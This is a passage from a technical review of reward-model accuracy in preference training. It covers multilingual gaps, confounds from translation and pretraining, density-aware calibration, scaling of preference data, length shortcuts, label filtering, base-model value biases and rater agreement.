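Gureja and colleagues use a published ranking to group languages by how much data exists for each, and find that models tend to do better in the data-rich classes. They give no correlation coefficient for this trend; the 0.92 in their paper is the correlation between models' English and multilingual scores. The trend is also loose. Averaging their full results by language gives about 69% for Indonesian, 65% for Hindi and 64% for Persian, although the ranking places Hindi and Persian in a richer class than Indonesian.

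Two things besides preference data could produce the gap, and the first is translation. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, scores fell by 1 to 3%, which is as large as the average gap for the prompted judges. Bad translation can also change which answer is better. Native speakers who judged a sample of the Spanish comparisons agreed with the original label 80% of the time before the researchers filtered and revised the data, and 98% afterwards. Part of that improvement came from conferring with annotators who had picked a helpful but harmful answer over a safe refusal, and updating the labels to fit the purpose of the safety questions.

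*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) gives a reason to take translation seriously. It tests language models' own answers on a task they solve almost perfectly in English, and finds large losses in French, including 17.6% for GPT-5, even though French data is plentiful. Results in French were sometimes worse than in Swahili or Telugu, which is hard to explain by data density. According to the paper's subtitle, translation errors and evaluation details skew such results.

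The second confound is pretraining. A ranking of languages by available data mostly reflects how much ordinary text was available for pretraining, before any training on preference pairs. A reward model trained on no Czech comparisons might still do well in Czech, because the underlying language model represents a Czech sentence much like its English translation. LeVine and colleagues suggest this is why their translated text behaved as if it were only slightly unfamiliar. If the features are similar enough across the two languages, then in the theory's terms English comparisons would cover the Czech ones well, and a count of Czech preference pairs would badly understate the coverage.

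Results from newer judges support that reading. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam et al., 2026) tested 22 models in 25 languages on comparing answers to questions about images. It added Kazakh because none of the M-RewardBench languages counts as low-resource. GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast each scored about 3 points lower in Kazakh than in English. The weakest commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored about 40% in nearly every language, including English, so language doesn't explain its low score. Most of these models are prompted judges with very broad pretraining, though, so their small gaps don't show that a scorer trained on English preferences would do as well.

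*MPO* (2025) measured the gap between preferred and rejected answers to safety questions in three chat models and found it much smaller in lower-resource languages, including Bengali and Swahili, than in high-resource ones. The chat models weren't trained reward models either, but the result is relevant because a smaller error can reverse a narrower gap.

### A shift that pairwise accuracy can't detect

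All of these accuracy figures come from comparing two answers in the same language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared scores across languages. They ran four trained reward models and four prompted judges on the M-RewardBench translations and found that the same content got higher scores in languages with less data. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81, and English had the lowest average score.

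A reward model can add a bonus to every answer written in Ukrainian and still rank pairs of Ukrainian answers well, because the bonus cancels out when both answers receive it. So if the two answers in each training pair share a language, the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't penalize the bonus. More pairs of this kind would improve the ranking within Ukrainian but would not remove the bonus.

The bonus matters when a developer uses one threshold for all answers, as safety filters often do. One Llama-based reward model ranked English safety pairs with 93% accuracy and Ukrainian ones with 87%, but a single threshold let through 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a loaded question about free speech leading to hate speech, the model ranked the two answers correctly in both languages. However, the worse answer, which accepts the premise,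 scored −4.51 in English and failed the threshold, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

Scores also tended to be higher where uncertainty was greater, as measured by how improbable the underlying language model rated the text. The language still had an effect after the researchers controlled for this uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues' theory recommends the opposite, a remedy called pessimism that lowers the score where data is thin. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues produced them with Google Translate and then had people check them. Some of the bonus could therefore be a reaction to translated prose, which would still be unrelated to the content of the answer.

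### Density measured case by case

Language is a crude proxy for data density because some topics in English have much more data than others, and an average over English hides the difference. Research on ordinary classifiers has measured density for each individual case. Unlike reward models, these classifiers assign an image or a text to a category. They don't involve pairs of answers, and each item has a label that the researchers treat as correct. The research is still relevant because it offers a method for measuring density and shows a pattern that reward models might share.

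Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, define the proximity of an item X as

$$D(X)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{dist}(X,X_i)\Big),$$

where X₁ to X_K are its nearest neighbours, K is 10, and the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the classifier's internal representations just before its output layer. An item whose neighbours lie 0.2 away on average has a proximity of 0.82. If they lie 2 away, it is 0.14. The neighbours come from a held-out validation set, which is easier to get at than the training set and should have a similar distribution.

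They then tested whether equal confidence means equal accuracy. For each of 504 public image classifiers, they split the validation images into five groups by proximity and kept the densest and the sparsest. They matched each of 10,000 images from the dense group with a sparse image of similar confidence, then did the same starting from the sparse group. Accuracy on the matched sets differed significantly for over 80% of the classifiers (72% after correcting for the number of tests), and was usually lower on the sparse images. The gap tended to be larger for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, than for older convolutional networks.

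Overfitting is a plausible cause. Accuracy was 31.7 points higher on the training images than on the validation images in the sparse group, but only 0.6 points higher in the dense group. A network that has memorised an isolated training example may make very confident predictions near that example without having learned anything that generalises.

The ordinary ECE can miss differences in calibration between dense and sparse cases because it averages over both. Suppose half the cases are dense and half are sparse, and a classifier gets 90% of the dense cases and 50% of the sparse ones right while reporting 70% confidence throughout. Its ECE is zero because its overall accuracy is also 70%. Xiong and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the proximity-informed ECE, which calculates the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each level of proximity before averaging. In this example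 it is 0.2. They prove that it is never smaller than the ordinary ECE.

The common repair, temperature scaling, divides all the classifier's raw outputs by one constant, so it can't treat crowded and empty regions differently. Their own correction can. In its simpler version, it sorts validation cases into bins by both confidence and proximity, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and moves the confidence part of the way:

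$$\hat P_{\text{new}}=\hat P+\lambda\,(\text{accuracy}-\text{average confidence}),\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

If the classifier is 80% confident but only 60% accurate in a sparse bin, the method lowers the confidence of a new 80% case there to 70%. It moves the confidence only halfway to the bin's accuracy because some bins have too few cases to give a reliable estimate. A second version estimates smooth densities instead of using bins.

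The results on text are the closest to what a reward model does. For a classifier that sorts questions by topic, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 4.6% to 0.5%, but the proximity-informed error was still 2.2%. Adding a correction for proximity reduced that to 1.3%. The correction helped less when Xiong and colleagues fitted it on some genres of text and applied it to others. There, the proximity-informed error fell from 3.5% for the uncorrected classifier to 2.8%.

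This probably doesn't conflict with LeVine and colleagues' finding that calibration was best far from the data. The photographs that Xiong and colleagues count as "sparse" are unusual, but they are still real photographs of one of the categories. They therefore resemble inputs just outside the training data, where LeVine's model was also overconfident. Neither set of photographs contains anything as far from the training data as a summary with three quarters of its words scrambled.

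*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) argues that density alone is still too coarse a basis for correcting confidence. In its example, two groups of cases lie in different places but have the same density, and the classifier gives both 60% confidence. The true frequency is 55% in one group and 65% in the other. A correction that uses only confidence and density puts both groups in the same bin, finds an average true frequency of 60%, and changes nothing.

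Their alternative compares each prediction with the labels around that particular case. If $y_j$ is the label of case j, and $W_j(x)$ is a weight that shrinks as j gets further from x, the local frequency is

$$\hat\theta(x)=\frac{\sum_j W_j(x)\,y_j}{\sum_j W_j(x)},$$

and a classifier is locally calibrated if its predicted probabilities are within some tolerance ε of $\hat\theta(x)$ at every case in the dataset. The weights involve a trade-off. If they fall off quickly, each estimate rests on a handful of neighbours and is noisy. If they fall off slowly, it mixes cases that have little in common. Barbera and colleagues train a small extra network that rearranges the representations and adjusts the probabilities to agree with the local frequencies.

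On three image datasets, this method had the lowest average local error, though not always by much. On one of them, its error was 0.0079, compared with 0.0086 for the next best method. On the other two, the largest error at any single location was still around 0.7, where zero is perfect, so some places remained badly calibrated even though the method was designed for local calibration.

The example of the two groups applies even more strongly to reward models. Suppose two topics are equally dense and a reward model is 80% confident on both. On one topic, raters have chosen the better answer, and the model is right 80% of the time. On the other, raters have mostly been misled by a confident tone, and the model is right 30% of the time. A full correction by density, fitted to the true answers, would report 55% for both topics, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. If the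 correction were fitted to the raters' labels instead, it might leave the model's confidence unchanged.

### What a direct test would need

A search of work published since 2025 found no study that groups a reward model's comparisons by how dense the training data is near them and then checks the model's rankings against a standard independent of the raters. The reward model studies described here mostly measure how often the model agrees with the labels. LeVine and colleagues used raters' choices between summaries as labels, and Gureja and colleagues used labels carried over from an English benchmark, though some of that benchmark's coding and mathematics items have checkable answers.

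Pukdee and colleagues come closest to testing this with their connectivity measure, but they compare whole datasets and take their labels from another reward model. Even across datasets, connectivity only roughly tracks accuracy. A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity to the test data of one trained on HH-RLHF (0.85 × 10⁻⁴ against 3.30 × 10⁻⁴), yet was slightly more accurate (74.8% against 74.0%). In their simulations, where they set the true scores themselves, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high. Raising connectivity helped only when the true scores were far enough apart for the learner to distinguish them.

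A direct test would start with a reward model whose training data is open. LeVine and colleagues avoided measuring distance to the training set partly because developers don't always release it. The test would then need a measure of density for comparisons, not prompts. The sparsity factor from the theory, $\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}$, provides one for a given set of features, and the distance to the nearest training comparisons is a simpler alternative. Both depend on the representation, which researchers would ideally choose before looking at the results. They would also ideally repeat the analysis with a second representation, from a model that never saw the preference data, because training can itself move familiar cases closer together or farther apart.

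The obvious way to measure accuracy against the truth is to use mathematics problems with known answers and programs that can be tested. The same pairs would also need new labels from the kind of raters who made the training data. For each comparison, researchers could then measure the reward model's accuracy against both the raters' labels and the correct answers, and see where the raters are wrong.

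Sorting existing comparisons by density would not isolate the effect of density on accuracy, because dense topics differ from sparse ones in other ways and may be easier. M-RewardBench includes a set of translations that people had rated. On German-to-English pairs, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better translation 87% of the time when the pair combined the best- and worst-rated translations, and 62.5% of the time when the two ratings were close. Language hardly explains the difference, since it was the same in both sets. If dense regions happened to contain more pairs with a large gap in ratings, the effect of those gaps on accuracy would look like an effect of density.

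Similar-looking answers cause a subtler problem. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are a reward model's internal representations of the preferred and the rejected answer, the update to its final layer from one training pair is proportional to

$$\big(1-\hat P(A\succ B)\big)\,(h_A-h_B).$$

The first factor is large when the model is wrong. The second is small when the model represents the two answers similarly, however wrong its prediction is. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) finds that the distance between these representations can dominate the learning signal, and that pairs of similar answers are common in reasoning tasks, where one wrong step may be the only difference. The model could therefore learn little from a region full of such pairs. The test should match dense and sparse comparisons on how similar the two answers are, as Xiong and colleagues matched images on confidence.

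Better still, the researchers could set the density themselves. They could choose half of 200 programming topics at random and train a reward model on 500 comparisons from each topic in that half and 10 from each of the others, then swap the halves and train a second model. Both models are trained on 51,000 comparisons, so a difference between them can't come from one having more data overall. Every topic is dense once and sparse once, so its difficulty cancels out. Some of what a model learns from dense topics will carry over to sparse ones through shared features, so the researchers should still measure the density around each comparison directly instead of inferring it from the topic's count.

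The test answers should come from the language model that the reward model is meant to judge. Razin and colleagues make this point about benchmarks in general. LeVine's results suggest it matters, because unfamiliar answers did more harm than unfamiliar prompts.

Such a test needs about 3,400 independent comparisons in each group to detect a difference between 75% and 72% accuracy by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). Splitting the data by both density and confidence multiplies the number needed. Small differences can also come from the software that runs the model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* evaluated the same language model twice on the same mathematics problems and got scores of 74.85% and 73.90%, because the software that batches the requests isn't deterministic. The paper treats differences of one or two points as unresolved unless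 a paired comparison clearly excludes zero. The 2-point drop with translated prompts in LeVine's experiment is of that size.

The analysis also has to separate topics by how often the raters were right. Raters might choose the working program 80% of the time on sorting algorithms but only 40% of the time on cryptography, where insecure code often looks neater. More comparisons should then raise label accuracy on both topics, but raise true accuracy on sorting and lower it on cryptography. If the analysis pooled the topics, the two effects on true accuracy could cancel, and the study would report no effect of density despite a large effect in each topic.

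Even a clear result would apply only to tasks with checkable answers. Raters can run a program or work through a sum, so they may be harder to fool on these tasks than when they judge medical advice or a political essay. Accuracy might therefore rise much more with data density in programming than in tasks where nobody can check the answers.

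## Does adding more preference data make reward models more accurate?

Several groups have varied the total amount of preference data, but nobody seems to have varied its density topic by topic. Varying the total is a cruder test because extra pairs from the same source add mostly common comparisons, but also a few of the rare ones that separate one feature from another.

### When the rater is also the standard

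The cleanest experiment uses no human raters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model both as the rater and as the standard of quality, so the labels did not differ systematically from the standard. They trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the large model scored those choices.

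The choices improved with more data, but ever more slowly, following √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve accounted for 99% of the variation in the results, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. On such a curve, increasing M from 600 to about 10,000 brings half of the gain that comes from increasing it to 300,000. When the researchers added random noise that flipped 33.6% of the labels, the gains still followed a curve of the same shape.

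### Fifteen million forum votes

Labels from people can also be systematically biased, and results with such labels are less uniform. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra vote. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, using each pair once, and tested them on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources.

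| Kind of test | Test sets | Loss as the training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Three sets in which the worse answer contains an inserted error or is polished but off-topic, incomplete or wrong | Fell steadily at every model size |
| Checkable answers | Six sets on code, mathematics, factual knowledge and exact instructions | 72B: fell on all six. 7B: fell slightly on two and rose on some harder ones. 1.5B: no improvement on any |
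| Subjective preference | Visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, expert ratings in HelpSteer2, and judgements by GPT-4 | Levelled off early or rose, at every model size |

The loss here is the Bradley–Terry loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it can rise because the model grows more overconfident as well as because it ranks more pairs wrongly.

More votes therefore made the largest model more accurate on problems with checkable answers, but no better at predicting what other raters would prefer. The gain may have occurred because StackExchange voters have often tried an answer and know whether it works. The same 15 million pairs did not improve the smallest model on checkable problems, presumably because it could not distinguish sound solutions from unsound ones.

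Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results largely to style. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while many raters like long, formatted answers. To test this explanation they added style to the prediction:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[r(x,A)-r(x,B)] + \beta^\top z\big).$$

Here z holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold phrases, each divided by the two answers' total. For example, comparing a 300-word answer with a 100-word answer gives (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5 for length, before a final normalisation. The researchers fitted α and β to each test's own labels. The β term then accounts for the raters' preferences about style, and the remaining loss reflects how well the scores predict the rest of their preferences.

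Style control changed the results considerably on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, especially for larger models and longer training. With it, the 72B model generally did better than the 7B model, though it still did slightly worse on the GPT-4 labels. Even with style control, the loss did not fall as training data grew, which the researchers call an open question. The HelpSteer2 results fit their explanation particularly poorly. These results were also flat but hardly changed under style control, so something other than length and formatting must have kept them from improving.

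Accuracy may depend partly on the type of reward model. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests reward models on pairs of written pieces matched for objective quality. Standard reward models picked the preferred piece 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and 27B models did worse than 7B ones. Reward models that write out their reasoning before judging reached 81.8%.

A reward model can also get better at judging answers while its agreement with raters stays flat. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, a user asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The human rater preferred an answer that "proved" it. The StackExchange-trained model scored that answer −1.84 and the correct disproof 0.76, so it was right, but label accuracy counts this as an error. A few such examples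 don't establish how often this happens, but they show why a flat curve on subjective labels is hard to interpret.

The instructions given to an AI judge can affect the measured benefit of more preference data as much as the choice of judge does. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, then scored the picks on two benchmarks that use AI judges. On Alpaca Eval, the 72B model did best after 0.6 million training pairs, while on Arena Hard it kept improving until 10 million. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to write its own answer first and to value concision. Alpaca Eval's judge is asked only which answer is best from a human perspective, and its scores closely tracked answer length unless the researchers corrected for length.

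### Shortcuts and biased labels

As in the painkiller example, the preferred answer in the StackExchange data is usually the longer one. On held-out pairs where the longer answer was preferred, the model reached about 82% accuracy very early in training and stayed there. On pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, its accuracy started at about 57% and rose by a similar amount each time the data doubled. Both groups came from the same forum and the same voters, but the data was less dense in pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, and the model had to use something better than length to get those right.

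To measure reliance on length, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If the order of the two answers is random, it reduces to

$$\varphi = 2 \times (\text{share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen}) - 1.$$

Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, which gives φ = 0.20. A model with the early accuracies above would choose the longer answer in 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43%, or about 66% of pairs, which gives φ = 0.33. If its accuracy on the rarer pairs, where raters prefer the shorter answer, rose to 70%, it would choose the longer answer in 61% of pairs, and φ would fall to 0.22. In the real measurements, the labels also correlated with length, the models' choices correlated with it more strongly, and this gap tended to shrink with more data and larger models.

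Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some excess. If length were the only available clue and raters chose the longer answer 60% of the time, the model would be most accurate if it always picked the longer answer, which would give a φ of 1. It would assign each pick only a 60% probability of being right, but best-of-N sampling takes the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. A weak clue can therefore strongly influence the answers users see until the model learns to use better clues.

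This excess is a shortcut, meaning that the model relies on a feature more than the raters' choices do. More data can remove it if the data includes enough exceptions and the model can represent whatever explains them. More labels of the same kind would not remove a bias in the labels, because that bias comes from the raters. In the example, they would bring the model's φ down towards 0.20 and leave it there, even if the raters should have ignored length.

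Raters probably shouldn't have ignored length altogether, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing the link between reward and length also lowered overall preference accuracy. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. So some of the raters' preference for length is justified, but we can't tell how much from the labels alone.

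Comparing reward models with people on altered answers helps to separate shortcuts from label bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena to measure how often models and people prefer an answer that has more of a given trait. For structured formatting, the mismatch between their preference rates was only about 15%, so the models' preference largely matches people's. For jargon and vagueness it was over 50%, which looks more like a shortcut. However, the people in the study were not the raters behind each model's training data, and those raters may have liked jargon more. Even a perfect match would not show that people's preferences were right.

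*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) attributes reliance on an irrelevant feature to labels that favour it on average and to its correlation with relevant features. Training on ties, pairs in which neither answer is preferred, reduced this reliance overall. The painkiller dataset had no such ties between long and short answers.

### Topics mattered less than sources

If accuracy depended mainly on how densely the training data covers a topic, a reward model trained on one subject should do badly on a general test. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a 7B model on different parts of StackExchange and, for comparison, on two other forums.

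| Source of training pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Checkable answers | Mean of five benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, all boards | 62.8 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| Programming board only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 62.3 |

Restricting the data to mathematics lowered scores by a tenth of a point on average, while switching to another forum lowered them by about nine points. Sampling more heavily from rare programming topics made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that preferences transfer across subjects, and they credit StackExchange's stricter quality control for its advantage over the other forums. The forums also differ in their users and in the kinds of answers they attract, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vote quality.

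These results are evidence against topic density as the main driver of general accuracy, but not against every kind of data density. Many of the same contrasts between answers, such as complete against partial or relevant against off-topic, occur on every board. Training on thousands of mathematics pairs may therefore prepare a reward model quite well to compare answers about cooking, especially if the base language model already knows about cooking. Topics may also matter a little, since the mathematics model beat the full mix by 75.0 to 72.5 on RM-Bench, where two of the four subject areas are code and mathematics.

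### Better labels or more labels

Adding data from many sources doesn't reliably help either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model on each of several dozen popular public datasets and then on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, while the best model trained on a single dataset averaged 69.4. A model trained on one dataset of harmlessness judgements matched only 41.9% of Chatbot Arena votes, less than the 50% expected by chance, perhaps because the less harmful answer is often the less helpful one.

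They then gathered 40 million public pairs and tried to improve the labels. Fewer than 20 annotators checked a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and run code to test it. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their instructions as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI labels, tested it on the human-checked ones, and used its mistakes to select the next pairs. They added up to eight similar pairs for each mistake. If the model ranked a pair correctly with probability p, they added 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four at 60% and one at 95%. The method adds data where the model is wrong or unsure, regardless of how much is already there.

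After eight rounds covering about a million pairs, the process ran without people on the remaining tens of millions. It kept original labels that agreed with both a reward model trained on the human-checked pairs and either the best model from the earlier rounds or the language-model judges. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained models on an earlier 16-million-pair version of the data at each round to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. The scores are averages over benchmarks.

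| Labels used in training | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The filtered sets produced better models than the larger original set. A model trained with another 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on the starting data alone. An 8B reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

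Human checking helped mainly because of how the annotators worked. Their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and of what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they used the full protocol with its tools. This fits well with systematic bias as the explanation, because an annotator who runs a program is less likely to be fooled by tidy code that doesn't work.

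The new 8B model was also more accurate on comparisons with checkable answers, scoring 83.4% against 62.5% for the previous Skywork model of the same size. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5%. The two models differ in both the amount and the quality of their data, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much each contributed. However, the experiment with the original labels suggests that more data alone would have helped little.

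Wang and colleagues are more sceptical about filtering. They used an existing reward model to discard pairs whose votes conflicted with its scores. This raised the mean score on the same five benchmarks by about nine points for the model trained on Quora data and by less than one for the model trained on StackExchange data. They then trained a model on the pairs that the filter had rejected most strongly. It scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so reversing all its choices would give 84.2%, about as good as a model trained on accepted pairs. They conclude that the rejected votes express genuine preferences rather than noise.

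That conclusion doesn't follow. Even if every vote had been a coin toss, the rejected pairs would still be exactly those whose labels contradict the filter, so a model trained on them would learn the filter's ranking in reverse. The experiment does show that filtering trains the new model to reproduce the filter's rankings, including its mistakes.

A filter's value therefore depends on its accuracy, which Liu and colleagues checked directly. People agreed with 86% of the labels their filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. A bias shared by the small group of annotators could still spread through all 26 million labels, and tests with checkable answers would reveal it only in subjects such as code and mathematics.

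### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model and can keep some of its earlier tendencies after preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this by having 10 leading open reward models score one-word answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the variants asked for the worst thing instead. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value, agency (which includes freedom and success) and communion (which includes love and friendship).

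On the positive questions, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Before any preference training, the Llama and Gemma models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

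To test whether more preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data led to smaller final gaps, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the others with that much data.

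Two other reward models, trained by a different group on more than 630,000 preference pairs, still had a large gap between Llama and Gemma. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. It may also have preserved the base model's values, so the amount of data isn't the only possible explanation for the gap.

None of this measures accuracy, because there is no correct answer to whether freedom is greater than love. One-word replies are also unlike most of the answers that reward models score. But the finding shows that the base model can influence rankings, separately from label bias and shortcuts learned from the preference data. Few preference pairs depend on a choice between freedom and love, so the base model's initial tendencies can decide such comparisons even when the full dataset is large.

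## How much do raters agree, and what does agreement prove?

Rater agreement is how often two raters give the same label to the same comparison. It limits how well any reward model can predict the labels. Dataset builders also cite it as evidence that the labels are good, but raters can agree on the worse answer.

### Measured rates

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports in unusual detail how often raters agreed in OpenAI's work on summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two varied outputs of the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, which included a summary by the post's own author.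 After discussing comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion can expose a mistake that one person missed, but it can also lead a hesitant colleague to go along with the others, so the 95% doesn't measure independent judgement.

Agreement in later datasets mostly falls in a similar range. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, cites 60 to 75% as typical of earlier studies and reports 74% for a mostly Chinese dataset. In *TaP* (2025), human raters came close to 80% on 300 samples. Agreement also depends on how many labels raters can choose from. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three raters chose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% expected from random guessing. Two raters picked at random would agree about 57% of the time. That is lower than 73%, but chance agreement here is 25% rather than 50%.

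The κ statistic (kappa) corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_{\text{chance}}}{1-A_{\text{chance}}},$$

where A is the observed agreement. With two equally common labels, chance is one half and κ = 2A − 1.

If raters agree more on common kinds of task, dense regions would also have cleaner labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Overall agreement was 71.4%, but it varied by topic.

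| Topic | Frequency in the dataset | κ | Equivalent two-way agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | High | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | High | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | Medium or low | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | Medium or low | 0.348 | 67% |

Raters agree more on the frequent topics. But claims about law or science are also easier to check than judgements about art, and four topics are too few to separate the effect of frequency from the effect of being easy to check.

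The pattern doesn't appear in a larger dataset from Nvidia, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Its weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.896 for 18,638 general comparisons and 0.894 for only 4,918 in science and mathematics. It was 0.897 for 8,857 code comparisons and 0.857 for 8,063 in languages other than English.

The agreement figures are also high partly because of filtering. The researchers collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed widely. Suppose five raters each choose between two answers by tossing a coin. At least three of them must match, so keeping the closest three would give perfect agreement on labels that contain no information. For the older HelpSteer2 answers, κ was 0.878 after similar filtering, while *Diverging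 Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389 using every rater's scores. The two figures come from different kinds of label, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

Instructions can also raise agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), revised instructions increased the share of unanimous judgements about correctness from 61% to 75%. Quan found that raters agreed more on which text was better overall if they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic. Either change could have made raters more accurate or just given them the same rule to follow.

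### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement does reveal accuracy under strong assumptions. Suppose one of two answers is better, each rater picks it with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two raters agree if both are right, with probability p², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². So

$$A=p^2+(1-p)^2, \qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2},$$

where the second equation assumes that raters are right more often than not. For A = 0.73, the square root is 0.68 and p is about 0.84. Raters who agree 73% of the time are therefore right about 84% of the time.

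Rater errors limit how often a reward model can match raters' labels. A perfect reward model, which always ranks the better answer higher, would match a single rater's label only 84% of the time, because the other 16% of labels are wrong. It would still agree with raters more often than raters agree with each other, because it makes no errors of its own.

Lv and colleagues overlook this when they call their 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. The formula implies that their raters are each right about 83% of the time. They tested their models against the majority vote of three experts, which would be right about 92% of the time. Their best model matched 65.7% of these majority votes, so it could be 26 points below the upper bound instead of 6.

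The ceiling is lower if some comparisons are much harder than others. Suppose all the experts agree on 42.8% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement is still 71.4%, but no model can predict random choices, so 71.4% would be the limit. The ceiling for Lv's majority labels is therefore between 71.4% and 92%, depending on how much the difficulty of the comparisons varies. For single labels with 73% agreement, the range is 73% to 84%. The small reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested matched 72.3% of the labels on similar summaries, so it could have had anywhere from less than 1 point to about 12 points of room to improve.

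Majority votes among three labellers provide a rough check on the assumptions. If labellers and researchers were all about 83% accurate on every comparison, which corresponds to 72% agreement, the majority should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. This close match is weak evidence, because similar figures in their study have error margins of two to three points. The check also can't detect mistakes that labellers and researchers shared.

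A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its automated judge matched people's choices 72.4% of the time, while two people agreed on only 59.1% of the pairs they both judged. At 59.1% agreement, the formula gives a ceiling of about 71%, so the automated judge did roughly as well as a perfect judge would. But the 59.1% comes from only 154 pairs, and sampling error alone could put the ceiling as high as 79%.

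### When raters make the same mistake

Suppose one answer flatters the user but is wrong, the other is right, and each rater independently picks the flattering one 90% of the time. Two raters agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, yet each is right only 10% of the time. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice would have a label accuracy of 90% and a true accuracy of zero.

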